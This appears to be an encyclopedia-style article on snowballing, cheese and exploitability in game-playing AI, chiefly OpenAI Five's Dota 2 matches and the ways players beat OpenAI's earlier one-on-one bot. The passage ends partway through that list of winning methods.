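# Snowballing and cheese strategies in game-playing AI

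## What snowballing, cheese and exploitability mean

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games against people or other programs. Many of its best-known programs are learning agents, which play a very large number of games and adjust a neural network to make the choices that led to wins more likely. The network is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. Such agents have beaten top human players at board games such as Go and video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Critics argue that some of the video-game wins came from early pressure, inhumanly precise control or a single well-practised plan.

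The question underlying the dispute is what winning nearly every game shows about an agent's skill. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 agent built by the AI company OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and days later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that beating the champions "does not prove a broad understanding" of what human opponents can come up with, and they opened the agent to everyone to find out whether it had that understanding.

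The question came up again when Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, challenged T1, the world champions at the similar game League of Legends, to play against Grok 5. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would have to watch the screen through a camera and click no faster than a professional; the match had no date as of April 2026. Limits like these remove an advantage of speed, but they don't stop an agent from winning with one rehearsed plan.

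### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Before the match, each player picks one hero to control from a pool of more than a hundred, each with its own abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base along three lanes guarded by towers. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying towers, and they spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A dead hero returns after a delay that grows as the match goes on, or immediately if the player pays gold. Fog of war hides every part of the map that a team's units and buildings can't see, so the team has to guess what hidden enemies are doing. OpenAI (2018) put the average match at 45 minutes.

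StarCraft and StarCraft II usually pit two players against each other, each running an economy and an army. A player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a few workers, who gather resources. Those resources can go into more workers, better technology or soldiers, and using them for one leaves less for the others. Fog of war also hides the opponent's choices here, so players send a unit to scout, because seeing the enemy's production buildings early reveals what is coming. In a rush, a player skips growth to attack in the first minutes. Zerg players rush with zerglings, which are fast and take few resources to make. Protoss players can put cannons next to the enemy base, and some players attack with their workers. If the defender survives, the attacker is usually left with the smaller economy.

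### Snowballing

In snowballing, a small early lead in a game makes the next gain easier, so the lead grows. In Dota 2, this happens mainly through gold. The winners of a fight earn more than the losers, buy better items, and enter the next fight stronger.

A toy model gives a feel for the size of the effect. Two teams of exactly equal skill fight until one of them leads by three fights, and that team wins the match. A team with a lead of $L$ fights wins the next one with probability $0.5 + 0.1L$, so 60% when it is one ahead and 70% when it is two ahead. Write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the chance of winning the whole match from those two leads. A team that is one ahead either goes two ahead or falls back to level, where equal teams have even chances. A team that is two ahead either wins outright or drops back to one. So

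$$W_1 = 0.6\,W_2 + 0.4 \times 0.5, \qquad W_2 = 0.7 + 0.3\,W_1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $W_1 = 0.6\,(0.7 + 0.3\,W_1) + 0.2 = 0.62 + 0.18\,W_1$, so $W_1 = 0.62/0.82 \approx 0.76$ and $W_2 \approx 0.93$. If leads gave no help, the probability of winning each fight would be 0.5, which would give $W_1 = 2/3$ and $W_2 = 5/6$.

| Lead in fights | Chance of winning the next fight | Chance of winning the match | Same, if leads gave no help |
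| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 70% | 93% | 83% |

Matches also get shorter, from nine fights on average to just under six.

Suppose one team always wins the first two fights, because it has drilled the opening, and is exactly average afterwards. It wins 93% of its matches. A team whose chance of winning each fight is 25 percentage points above average, whatever the lead, also wins 93%. The two teams have very different skills, but their win rates differ only if each starts two fights behind with the opening already over. The opening specialist then wins 7% of the time and the all-round team 41%.

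Real matches show the same pattern, though less clearly. In *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024) modelled a match minute by minute, with teams gathering gold peacefully in some minutes and fighting in others, and fitted the model to 7,230 professional Dota 2 games. In the fitted model, the richer team wins a fight with probability $1/(1+e^{-5.85x})$, where $x$ is its lead as a fraction of the poorer team's wealth. A 10% lead gives about 64%, and a 20% lead about 76%. They could not measure the teams' skill, so they fitted the curve as if all teams were equally good. Better teams tend both to get rich and to win fights, so some of the apparent effect of gold is probably due to skill.

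Both teams keep earning gold between fights, so a fixed lead becomes a smaller percentage over time. A lead of 2,000 gold is 10% over a team that has 20,000 but 4% over one that has 50,000, and by the formula a 4% lead gives only a 56% chance of winning the next fight. A team that gets ahead early therefore has good reason to fight again soon.

In the gaming press, Mein-MMO's *The champions of DOTA 2 have no chance against the AI* also described OpenAI Five's play against the champions as snowballing, with the first kills as the foundation of victory. This account covers how the lead grew but leaves open how much skill it took to get it.

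### Cheese, narrow strategies and exploits

Cheese is players' word for a simple, risky plan that wins against an unprepared opponent and usually fails against a prepared one. An early zergling rush is the standard example. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rush beats 90% of the opponents who fail to scout it and 20% of those who do scout it. If 43% of opponents fail to scout it, the rush wins about half its games. If 90% fail to scout it, the rush wins 83%, even though the player using it is no more skilled.

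A plan is cheese if it fails once the opponent knows about it, so attacking early is not cheese in itself. Sapienza, Peng and Ferrara (2018) found in *Performance Dynamics and Success in Online Games* that highly skilled Dota 2 players are more aggressive than other players and try to end matches early. An agent that attacks from the first minute may therefore be doing what strong humans do.

A narrow strategy is a plan that wins under particular rules or against particular opponents without most of the skills that people think the game demands. Every cheese is a narrow strategy, but not every narrow strategy is risky, because the rules may exclude its counter. OpenAI Five's matches allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes then in the game, so a plan that only an excluded hero could counter was safe in those matches but not in the full game. Rule changes can also weaken a narrow strategy. In early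 versions of StarCraft, a Zerg player could field six zerglings before the other races had a comparable force. In 2001 Blizzard, the game's developer, raised the price of the building that produces zerglings, which made the rush slower and weaker. Players who depended on it lost games they would have won the week before, even though their ability hadn't changed.

Critics use the word cheese for two complaints about AI agents, which need different evidence. The first is that an agent wins by cheese. To support this, a critic has to show that the agent's usual plan fails once opponents have prepared for it. The second is that an agent loses to cheese, meaning that a crude trick beats an agent that otherwise plays well. One repeatable trick is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence about how the agent wins its other games. An agent can have either fault without the other. A bot that only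 rushes may defend very well against rushes because it met thousands of them in training, while an agent that plays patient, varied long games may have no answer to cannons built beside its base.

An exploit is a repeatable way to beat a particular agent by using a weakness in its play. Some exploits are ordinary cheese. Others would fail against any competent human and work only because the agent responds badly to them.

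### Self-play and why it can go in circles

Agents for these games usually learn by self-play, training on games against current or past copies of themselves. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest form of self-play as a loop in which each new agent is trained to beat the current one and then becomes the next opponent. Self-play is attractive because it keeps the opponent at a useful level. An agent that always beats a weak opponent has almost nothing left to learn from it.

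The loop relies on the assumption that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats every earlier agent. This holds in transitive games, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as games where, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Players in such a game can be ranked by strength, and ratings such as Elo, which reduce skill to one number, rely on the same assumption.

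In rock-paper-scissors, repeatedly training an agent to beat the previous one doesn't lead to lasting improvement. If the first agent always plays rock, training against it produces an agent that always plays paper. Training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock. Each new agent wins every game against the one before, but after three rounds the process is back where it started.

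Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. They name StarCraft and poker as games where cycles often arise because players move simultaneously or without seeing everything. In StarCraft, a player who builds only workers loses to a rush, the rush loses to a player who spent early on defence, and the defensive player falls behind the one who built only workers. Because of fog of war, players must commit to a strategy before they know which kind of opponent they face.

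Researchers can measure how cyclic a game is, at least among the agents they have. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) separates strength from cycling by sorting strategies into clusters, where a cluster's position represents strength and its size represents the amount of cycling at that strength. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues graphed which agents do well against which. Versions of the Go program AlphaGo fell into a strongly transitive order, and the StarCraft II agents of DeepMind's AlphaStar project also had a large transitive component, while agents for a simulated soccer game had more tangled relations. These findings depend on which agents the graphs include. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone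 who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

A common remedy is to keep training against old opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, to avoid what OpenAI called "strategy collapse". An agent that still sometimes faces rock has a reason to remember how to beat it. But past versions use only strategies that the agent has already tried, so it doesn't learn to defend against those that never came up in training.

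*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, distinguishes between games with and without hidden information. In games like chess and Go, where both players see everything, there is a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit. The proof does not guarantee that a trained network has reached the equilibrium, and in *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero, a self-play program for games without hidden information.

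### Best response and exploitability

A more direct way to look for weaknesses is to hold the agent fixed and search for whatever beats it. The best response to an agent is the strategy that does best against that one fixed opponent. Exploitability is then the highest win probability that any opponent can reach against the agent, minus one half:

$$\text{exploitability}(A) = \max_{B}\, P(B \text{ beats } A) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

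A draw counts as half a win, and in a game with unequal sides the players take each side equally often. Exploitability is 0 if no opponent can do better than even, and 0.5 if some opponent wins every time. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 0.5. If an agent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and draws a quarter. That opponent scores 0.625, so the agent's exploitability is 0.125. An agent that picks each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

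Win rate is an agent's average result against the opponents it actually played, while exploitability measures how much the strongest possible opponent could gain against it. If an agent always loses to one trick but wins every other game, and one challenger in 200 knows the trick, its win rate is 99.5% even though its exploitability is 0.5, the worst possible.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game the size of Dota 2 or StarCraft. Finding an exact best response requires working through the whole tree of possible positions, and even two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker, has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Researchers instead train an exploiter, an agent whose only goal is to beat the one being tested. They hold the tested agent fixed, which makes it part of the exploiter's environment, so they can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

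Training an exploiter gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability. If an exploiter reliably wins 80% of its games, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3. If the exploiter only breaks even, a better one might still win every game, and the same is true when a human challenger fails. The bound can be well below the true value even for simple agents. Timbers and colleagues tested their method in a restricted form of Texas hold'em against a very crude bot that calls every bet, whose true exploitability they knew. A best response wins 2.33 big blinds per game from that bot (the big blind is a standard unit of betting), while their trained exploiter won 1.61, almost a third less.

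Exploitability is a limited measure of skill because it doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is maximally exploitable, as is a program that resigns on the first move, though the first is obviously the better player. They suggest also measuring how hard the best response is to learn, for instance by how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. An exploit that a casual player finds in an afternoon can produce the same exploitability as one that takes weeks of computation, but only the first is likely to turn up in ordinary play.

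## OpenAI Five's early-pressure style in professional matches

OpenAI Five lost four of its first five games against professional teams, all in August 2018, and won the next twelve, the last of them in April 2019. The early versions forced fights whether or not they were ahead. The final version could also wait, though it still relied heavily on fighting as a group.

### How OpenAI trained the agent

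OpenAI Five runs five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. The copies share the same parameters and see almost the same inputs, with an extra input telling each copy which hero it controls. They cannot send each other messages. The network receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can currently see, rather than the picture on the screen. Berner and colleagues explain that fog of war limits the bots as it limits humans, although The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* says they can see the whole map. The bots do take in every visible detail at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it.

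OpenAI Five picks an action 7.5 times a second and reacts to a new event in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a typical human visual reaction. A version from June 2018 reacted in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI slowed the agent to 200 milliseconds for its August matches and saw no sign that it played differently.

OpenAI Five trained entirely through self-play, with a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. Each older version had a score that dropped when the current agent beat it, and versions with higher scores appeared more often. The agent therefore played most of these games against older versions that could still beat it.

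A win or loss at the end of a long match says little about which of thousands of actions mattered, so OpenAI also rewarded events along the way. These are some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
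| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

The reward for a kill is negative because the agent already gets rewarded for the large amount of gold and experience a kill brings. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so heroes gained nothing from events that helped both sides equally. A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards. OpenAI raised it during training from 0.3 to 1, at which point all five heroes split every reward equally. With full sharing, a death lowers each hero's reward by only 0.2, while taking an outermost tower early in the match earns each hero as much as 2.25. Dying to take a tower can then be worthwhile, even after subtracting what the enemy gains from the kill.

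Heroes grow much stronger during a match and collect far more gold late on. To stop training from concentrating on the end of the game, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrinks with time:

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho \times 0.6^{\,T/10},$$

where $\rho$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of minutes since the match began. For gold, this offsets the growth in income. The basic reward for a tower doesn't grow, however, so the same outermost tower is worth 1.35 at ten minutes and 0.81 at twenty. The reward therefore gave the agent a reason to take towers early, beyond whatever the tower did for its chance of winning.

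A small experiment suggests that these rewards did shape its early game. Berner and colleagues trained an agent with no reward except for winning or losing. It learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but only after much more training. After watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less well and had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. They also made this agent give weight to rewards much further into the future, so the change in rewards may not account for the whole difference.

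OpenAI's programmers wrote fixed rules for some decisions instead of training the system to make them. These rules determined the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, which items they kept ready to use, and how they used the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to a hero. The matches excluded most of the heroes, as well as items that let a player control several units at once.

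OpenAI Five chose its heroes with a separate search program. One of the network's outputs estimates its chance of winning, and on the first frame of a match this estimate depends mostly on the two line-ups. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairings of line-ups, few enough to evaluate every one in advance. At each turn, the program picked the hero that left the best estimate after the opponent's strongest replies. Evaluating every pairing is much harder with the full hero pool.

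### Early agents and the August 2018 Benchmark

Early in training, the agent went for large group fights and neglected to build up resources for later. If it got ahead, it often won in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided the early fights, the agent fell too far behind to recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. This strategy is close to cheese because it depended on opponents not knowing to avoid those fights.

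OpenAI noticed at one stage that all five heroes stayed in a single lane and fought whoever came. This was an extreme form of what players call a deathball, in which the whole team moves together to force fights and destroy buildings. It earned quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by randomly assigning heroes to lanes in training and penalising them for leaving, although a later test showed that this made little difference.

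By June 2018 the agent was beating amateur teams with a more elaborate version of the plan. OpenAI described its heroes ambushing opponents who had advanced too far, then grouping up to take towers before the other team could organise a defence. The agent often gave up its own safest lane to attack the enemy's. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years, and the commentator and former professional William "Blitz" Lee said it had taken him eight years to learn. The agent also gave a lot of early gold to support heroes, who usually go without so that a teammate can grow strong. The team's damage therefore peaked sooner, which gave the agent good reason to attack before the peak passed.

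On 5 August, OpenAI Five played a public match, the Benchmark, against Blitz and four other players, all in the top 0.05% of Dota 2 players and most of them former professionals. A warm-up team from the audience lost within 14 minutes. The main human team surrendered the first game in less than 22 minutes and the second after about 25. OpenAI Five led the first game by 13 kills to 4 after ten minutes, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. Merlini, one of the human players, said that the bots attacked him behind his own lines as the first wave of creeps arrived, which rarely happens in normal play. His teammate Fogged said that human teams stop to consider whether they are strong enough to fight, while the bots attacked at once.

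The courier rule made these attacks easier to sustain. At the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a normal team at the time had only one, which enemies could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) stated that the extra couriers "led Five to develop its signature high-pressure playstyle". A hero low on health normally has to leave the attack to heal, but a private courier can keep bringing it healing items where it stands so that it can carry on towards the enemy base.

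Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hero can fight for a minute before it needs healing, and that going home and returning takes another minute. Without courier deliveries, it spends half its time at the front, so a team of five has two or three heroes there on average. With constant deliveries, the team has nearly five. The humans at the Benchmark had the same couriers, but if they went home out of habit, they had two or three heroes at the front against five. A lead gained this way could then snowball. The humans also had little experience of a rule that the agent had always trained under. The Wire relayed this complaint from a Reddit user, who compared the match to one between teams trained in two different games.

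In the second game, MoonMeander was about to kill one of the agent's heroes when a courier delivered a healing item, which the agent used instantly. He told PC Gamer that no human could have done it.

For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up of heroes for the agent. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before the start and peaked at 17%, and it lost after almost 36 minutes. Its play in the middle and late game looked confused. In the discussion thread *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, the pseudonymous writer gwern suggested that the agent focused on the early game because it either couldn't learn much about later stages or didn't need to. If so, humans could win by surviving the first rush in exchange for an advantage later.

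Self-play offers a plausible mechanism for this suggestion, because when both sides push hard, training games end early and the agent gets little practice at the late game. The third game is weak evidence for it, though, because the agent's line-up was so bad that it would probably have lost even if it understood the late game well. Another user asked whether attacking early might simply be the best way to play, and gwern accepted that it might be.

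Four days after the Benchmark, the agent played a private series against Team Secret, a leading professional team. It won the first game when Team Secret surrendered after 17 minutes, then lost the next two in about 49 and 39 minutes. Each hero still had its own courier in all three games.

### The losses at The International

On 18 August, OpenAI switched training to a single courier that enemies could kill. Four days later, the agent faced paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, at The International, the game's annual world championship. It lost after 52 minutes, and the next day it lost to a team of Chinese star players after almost 46 minutes.

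OpenAI reported that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) reported that the bots got more kills than the humans and won most of the team fights because they controlled each hero precisely. They were weaker between fights, when they placed wards (which reveal hidden parts of the map) poorly and made fewer ambushes on other lanes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) reported that the agent roughly kept up in kills but seldom in gold. Winning fights was not enough because the humans earned more from the rest of the map.

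The Wire observed that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up even when nothing required them to stay together, which left openings for the humans. They also played as if a courier could always reach them, and they used powerful spells on targets too weak to warrant them. Synced also listed strange item choices among the agent's mistakes, but those reflect OpenAI's hand-written buying rules more than what the agent had learned.

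Sources disagree about whether the new courier rule caused the losses. OpenAI said it didn't believe so and attributed them to too little training, remaining bugs and the parts of the system that still followed fixed rules. Team Secret, a strong team, had already beaten the agent twice while every hero had a private courier, which gives OpenAI's explanation some support. But Synced reported that the switch had made the agent play worse. Susan Zhang, an OpenAI researcher, told Synced that the bots needed time to train and that the team didn't have "that much time right now".

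The style also seems to have changed. In a discussion of the paiN match, gwern relayed game-AI researcher Mike Cook's observation that the bots appeared less aggressive with one courier. They also went twice for Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that gives a large reward when killed, and let part of their base fall while they did so.

Several other things changed in the same few weeks. A new version of Dota 2 came into use the day before the courier switch, the opponents were stronger than at the Benchmark, and a third party had chosen the line-ups. In the last days OpenAI also made hurried changes to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network. Berner and colleagues later listed this among the project's bloopers. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to replay the same opponents and line-ups under both courier rules. The switch probably did some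 harm because the agent had little time to adjust, but the Team Secret games make it doubtful that keeping the old rule would have been enough to win.

### From Team Lithium to OG

This is the agent's record against strong human teams from August 2018 on, as Berner and colleagues list it, with the length of each game in minutes and seconds:

| Date | Opponent | Couriers | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
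| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | One per hero | Won 21:38, won 24:56, lost 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | One per hero | Won 17:00, lost 48:46, lost 38:55 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | One per team | Lost 52:29 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | One per team | Lost 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | One per team | Won 48:57, won 48:16, won 31:33 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | One per team | Won 24:29, won 25:08, won 27:36, won 25:30 |
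| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | One per team | Won 17:11, won 31:33, won 28:16 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | One per team | Won 38:18, won 20:51 |

In August, the agent won every game that ended within 25 minutes and lost every game that lasted longer than 35. A team that could only win early would produce these results, but losing teams can also prolong a match by defending, and surrenders shortened all three wins.

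The pattern changed in October, when the agent beat Team Lithium twice in games of over 48 minutes, with one courier and the same kind of fixed line-ups as at The International. By then it had trained for six more weeks, with a network more than three times as large. The series shows that the agent could win a long game against professionals, but not that it would have won a rematch against paiN, since Lithium may have been an easier opponent.

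OpenAI Five had improved by the time it played OG, the reigning world champions, which OpenAI attributed to using eight times as much training computation as it had for The International. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost there. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher, pointed out that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world by then, but he didn't think that mattered much.

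By its own estimate, OpenAI Five had an advantage before the first game started. Its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG picked their first hero, and rose further with OG's next two picks. The estimate comes from self-play, so it predicts what would happen if both teams played like OpenAI Five. Even so, OG were choosing from a small pool of heroes that OpenAI Five's drafting program had searched completely.

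The agent got the first kill within seconds, according to The Register, and within minutes it put its chance of winning at 80%. About five minutes in, OG killed three of its heroes in quick succession, and the agent's estimate fell. The game then stayed close, and OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. Around then, the agent killed three of OG's heroes in a row and gathered all five of its own in the middle lane, and its estimate rose to 95%. It then broke into OG's base and won after 38 minutes.

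In the first game, OpenAI Five's opening advantage disappeared, and the lead that eventually snowballed began with a fight in the 18th minute, when the game was close. The second game fits the early-pressure description better. After a calmer start, OpenAI Five killed opponents one by one, its lead in gold and kills kept growing, and the game ended in less than 21 minutes.

OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, said afterwards that he had expected to win the first game. "We just had to split them up and exploit their flaws," he told the audience. His plan was the usual answer to a deathball, which is to spread the fight over the map so that one group can't be everywhere.

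### Did the agent know only one plan?

A reader commenting on an analysis by the statistics site Dotabuff argued that the agent only played deathball, and that this worked because the hero pool excluded heroes who can kill creep waves quickly and hold towers alone, such as Keeper of the Light. A normal human team gives most of its gold to one or two players. If Keeper of the Light stalls the push for long enough, those players' heroes grow too strong for a team that shared its gold evenly.

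This is only one player's opinion, but the player named a specific counter that the rules excluded. If the player is right, the agent's plan was a narrow strategy. OpenAI retired the agent from competition while the hero pool was still limited to 17 heroes, so no professional team got to try the counter.

The final agent's behaviour doesn't fit the charge very well. Berner and colleagues report that it still relied on large group battles and pressed hard when it had a significant lead, but that it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind, an ability the early agents lacked. However, their account summarises comments by human players, and they warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously. They don't report how often it recovered from a deficit.

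OpenAI had trained extra outputs to predict which heroes would help destroy each enemy building. In the first OG game, these outputs correctly predicted for several buildings that all five heroes would take part. For a few others, one or two heroes were busy elsewhere on the map. At one tower, two heroes attacked without the others until OG's players chased them off, and creeps finished the tower half a minute later. The agent could evidently divide its team, though it grouped up more often.

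Dotabuff's analysis of both OG games found a more varied opening than "deathball" suggests. Human players mostly stay in one lane for the first several minutes. The agent kept moving heroes between lanes so that three would suddenly attack two opponents, and sometimes then did the same in another lane. It also paid early and often to revive dead heroes immediately, which kept the team at full strength and collecting experience. Dotabuff judged that the agent had mostly arrived at the same tactics as human players and won mainly through correct split-second decisions.

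That judgement suggests a different explanation for the one-sided wins. A team that calculates damage precisely and always hits the same target will win most even fights, so its preference for starting them may be a sensible use of its best skill. A critic could answer that this also limits what we can learn from the wins, because a team that good at fighting rarely needs a second plan.

Most of the evidence that OpenAI Five had more than one plan comes from October 2018 or later. The criticism that it relied on a single plan is fairly convincing for the August 2018 version, which won only short games and struggled in longer ones. The April 2019 version still strongly preferred to fight as a group, but it could wait, split up and win from an even position.

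### How far ahead the agent could plan

gwern had also argued that the training method should make it very hard to learn long-range plans. The method discounts future rewards, so that a reward counts for less the further away it is. OpenAI described the rate by a time horizon,

$$H = \frac{0.133\ \text{seconds}}{1-\gamma},$$

where 0.133 seconds is the time between two actions and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A reward $t$ seconds away then counts for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its full value. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward ten minutes away keeps less than 4% of its value. With a horizon of 12 minutes, it keeps 43%.

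Berner and colleagues continued training an agent that had used the 180-second horizon, giving each new version a different horizon, and measured how often each version beat the original. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains were smaller at the longest horizons.

An agent that planned only from one fight to the next should have gained little from rewards that far ahead, so the result is evidence that OpenAI Five could plan beyond the next few moments. It is weaker evidence that the agent knew more than one plan, because a single plan of gathering the team, taking three towers and entering the enemy base can take ten minutes. The opponent in the test was also an earlier version of the same agent, which probably shared most of its habits.

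### Rerun

After the OG match, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch for two months, using the final rules and network design from the start. Rerun used about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI Five had needed. It won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped its training.

OpenAI Five's exploitability is therefore at least 0.48 out of a possible 0.5 under the restricted rules it played by. It beat the world champions but was far from unbeatable, and OpenAI's practice of carrying one network through months of rule changes had left it weaker than training from scratch would have.

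OpenAI Five lost almost every game to Rerun, but this does not show that its skills were narrow. Rerun was trained by self-play, not as an exploiter aimed at OpenAI Five, and may have been better at everything. OpenAI Five itself had beaten its August version 99.9% of the time, yet that version had kept games against professionals close for 20 minutes or more.

Rerun's score also doesn't show that it had a broader style of play. When OpenAI had Rerun estimate the chances of winning throughout the first OG game, its estimates came to match OpenAI Five's, although the two had trained separately. Rerun may have learned to play in much the same way, only better. Berner and colleagues list no matches between Rerun and professional teams.

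Rerun could also have helped to settle whether OpenAI Five's style depended on private couriers. OpenAI Five learned the style with private couriers and kept many of its early habits when the rule changed, but Rerun never had private couriers. If Rerun pushed just as hard from the first minutes, the rewards or the game itself would be enough to produce the style. Berner and colleagues report how often Rerun won, but not how it played.

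### Adding more heroes

OpenAI expected it could add the missing heroes without much trouble. Berner and colleagues trained agents with hero pools of different sizes and compared their early progress. Training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They estimated that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similar level with about 20% more training, but warned that the slowdown might get worse later in training.

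Every evaluation game used the same five heroes, whatever the size of the hero pool. This was a fair way to measure how much the extra heroes slowed learning on the original ones, but it didn't test how well the agents played the other 75 or how they coped when an opponent used them.

A longer trial, in which OpenAI trained the agent with up to 25 heroes for several weeks after The International, went less well. The agent's play with the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5% of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI didn't find out why, but guessed that the network was too small, that the larger pool needed better matchmaking in training, or that the agent needed more time to learn the new heroes as well as the ones it already played well.

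The trial suggests that learning to play a new hero at a professional level is much harder than the early experiment implied. It leaves open whether the agent's usual plan would have worked against those heroes. Testing that would have required a team to play them against the agent, and even the public matches that followed kept the limited hero pool.

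## What the public found when OpenAI opened its Dota 2 bots to everyone

OpenAI held two open challenges for its Dota 2 bots. In August 2017, players found several simple ways to beat its one-on-one bot. In April 2019, OpenAI Five lost only 42 of 7,257 games, but ten of those were to the same team. Professionals who play an agent on stage get a few games and mostly play as they would against a person. An open challenge lets far more people try strategies that no professional would risk in front of a crowd.

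### The one-on-one bot

Before OpenAI built a team of bots, it trained a single bot for one-on-one Dota 2, a format that some tournaments include. Both players control the same hero, Shadow Fiend, in the middle lane. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or by destroying the opponent's first tower. The bot learned through self-play. In early July 2017 it barely managed its first win against a semi-professional tester, and a month later it was beating top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives these results from the week of The International:

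| Date | Opponent | Bot's wins and losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, against the previous day's bot | 1–2 |
| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

Sumail, one of the best one-on-one players, won two of his three games against one version of the bot, but he called the next day's version unbeatable. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), that week's announcement, described the bot as undefeated against many top professionals, including Sumail, which was true of the newest version.

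Pajkatt won his game by buying an early magic wand, which was not in any of the few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) that OpenAI had written for the bot. A wand gains a charge when a visible enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can spend the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight that it seemed likely to win, then healed himself with the wand and other items and won. The bot was usually good at predicting who would win a fight, but in training it had only faced copies of itself, which never had an early wand.

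OpenAI fixed this by adding Pajkatt's build to the training list, so the bot would face it in self-play. By Thursday, Sumail had noticed that the bot was casting spells out of its opponent's sight. This stops the opponent's wand from gaining a charge, a rule OpenAI's team hadn't known. The bot probably learned the trick because its training opponents now carried wands. It found a good counter through self-play within days, but only after a human had shown OpenAI what was missing from training.

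Self-play caused another problem that week. On Wednesday the team found that the latest bot lost a lot of health in the first minute. It was baiting its opponents into attacking too eagerly, which worked against other bots. Arteezy was due before more training could fix this, so OpenAI used Monday's bot for the first wave of creeps and the new one for the rest of the game. Further self-play taught the bots to counter the bait, and the habit disappeared.

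### How players beat it

The professionals had played 30 games in total. OpenAI then set up the bot at an event at The International, where attendees played more than 1,000 games against it and tried to beat it by any means they could think of. OpenAI sorted the winning methods into three kinds.

One strategy was creep pulling. The player walks behind the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appear and gets each new wave to chase him immediately. He leads the creeps away from the lane and returns for the next wave, until dozens are following him around the map. With no enemy creeps to hold them back, the player's own creeps keep reaching the bot's tower and eventually wear it down, so the player wins without having to fight the bot.

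Another method used two cheap items. Orb of Venom makes the player's attacks poison and slow their target, and Wind Lace makes the player move faster. A player who buys both at the start can catch the bot at level one and keep hitting it as it retreats. The player then has to snowball, using the gold and experience from the first kill to get the second.

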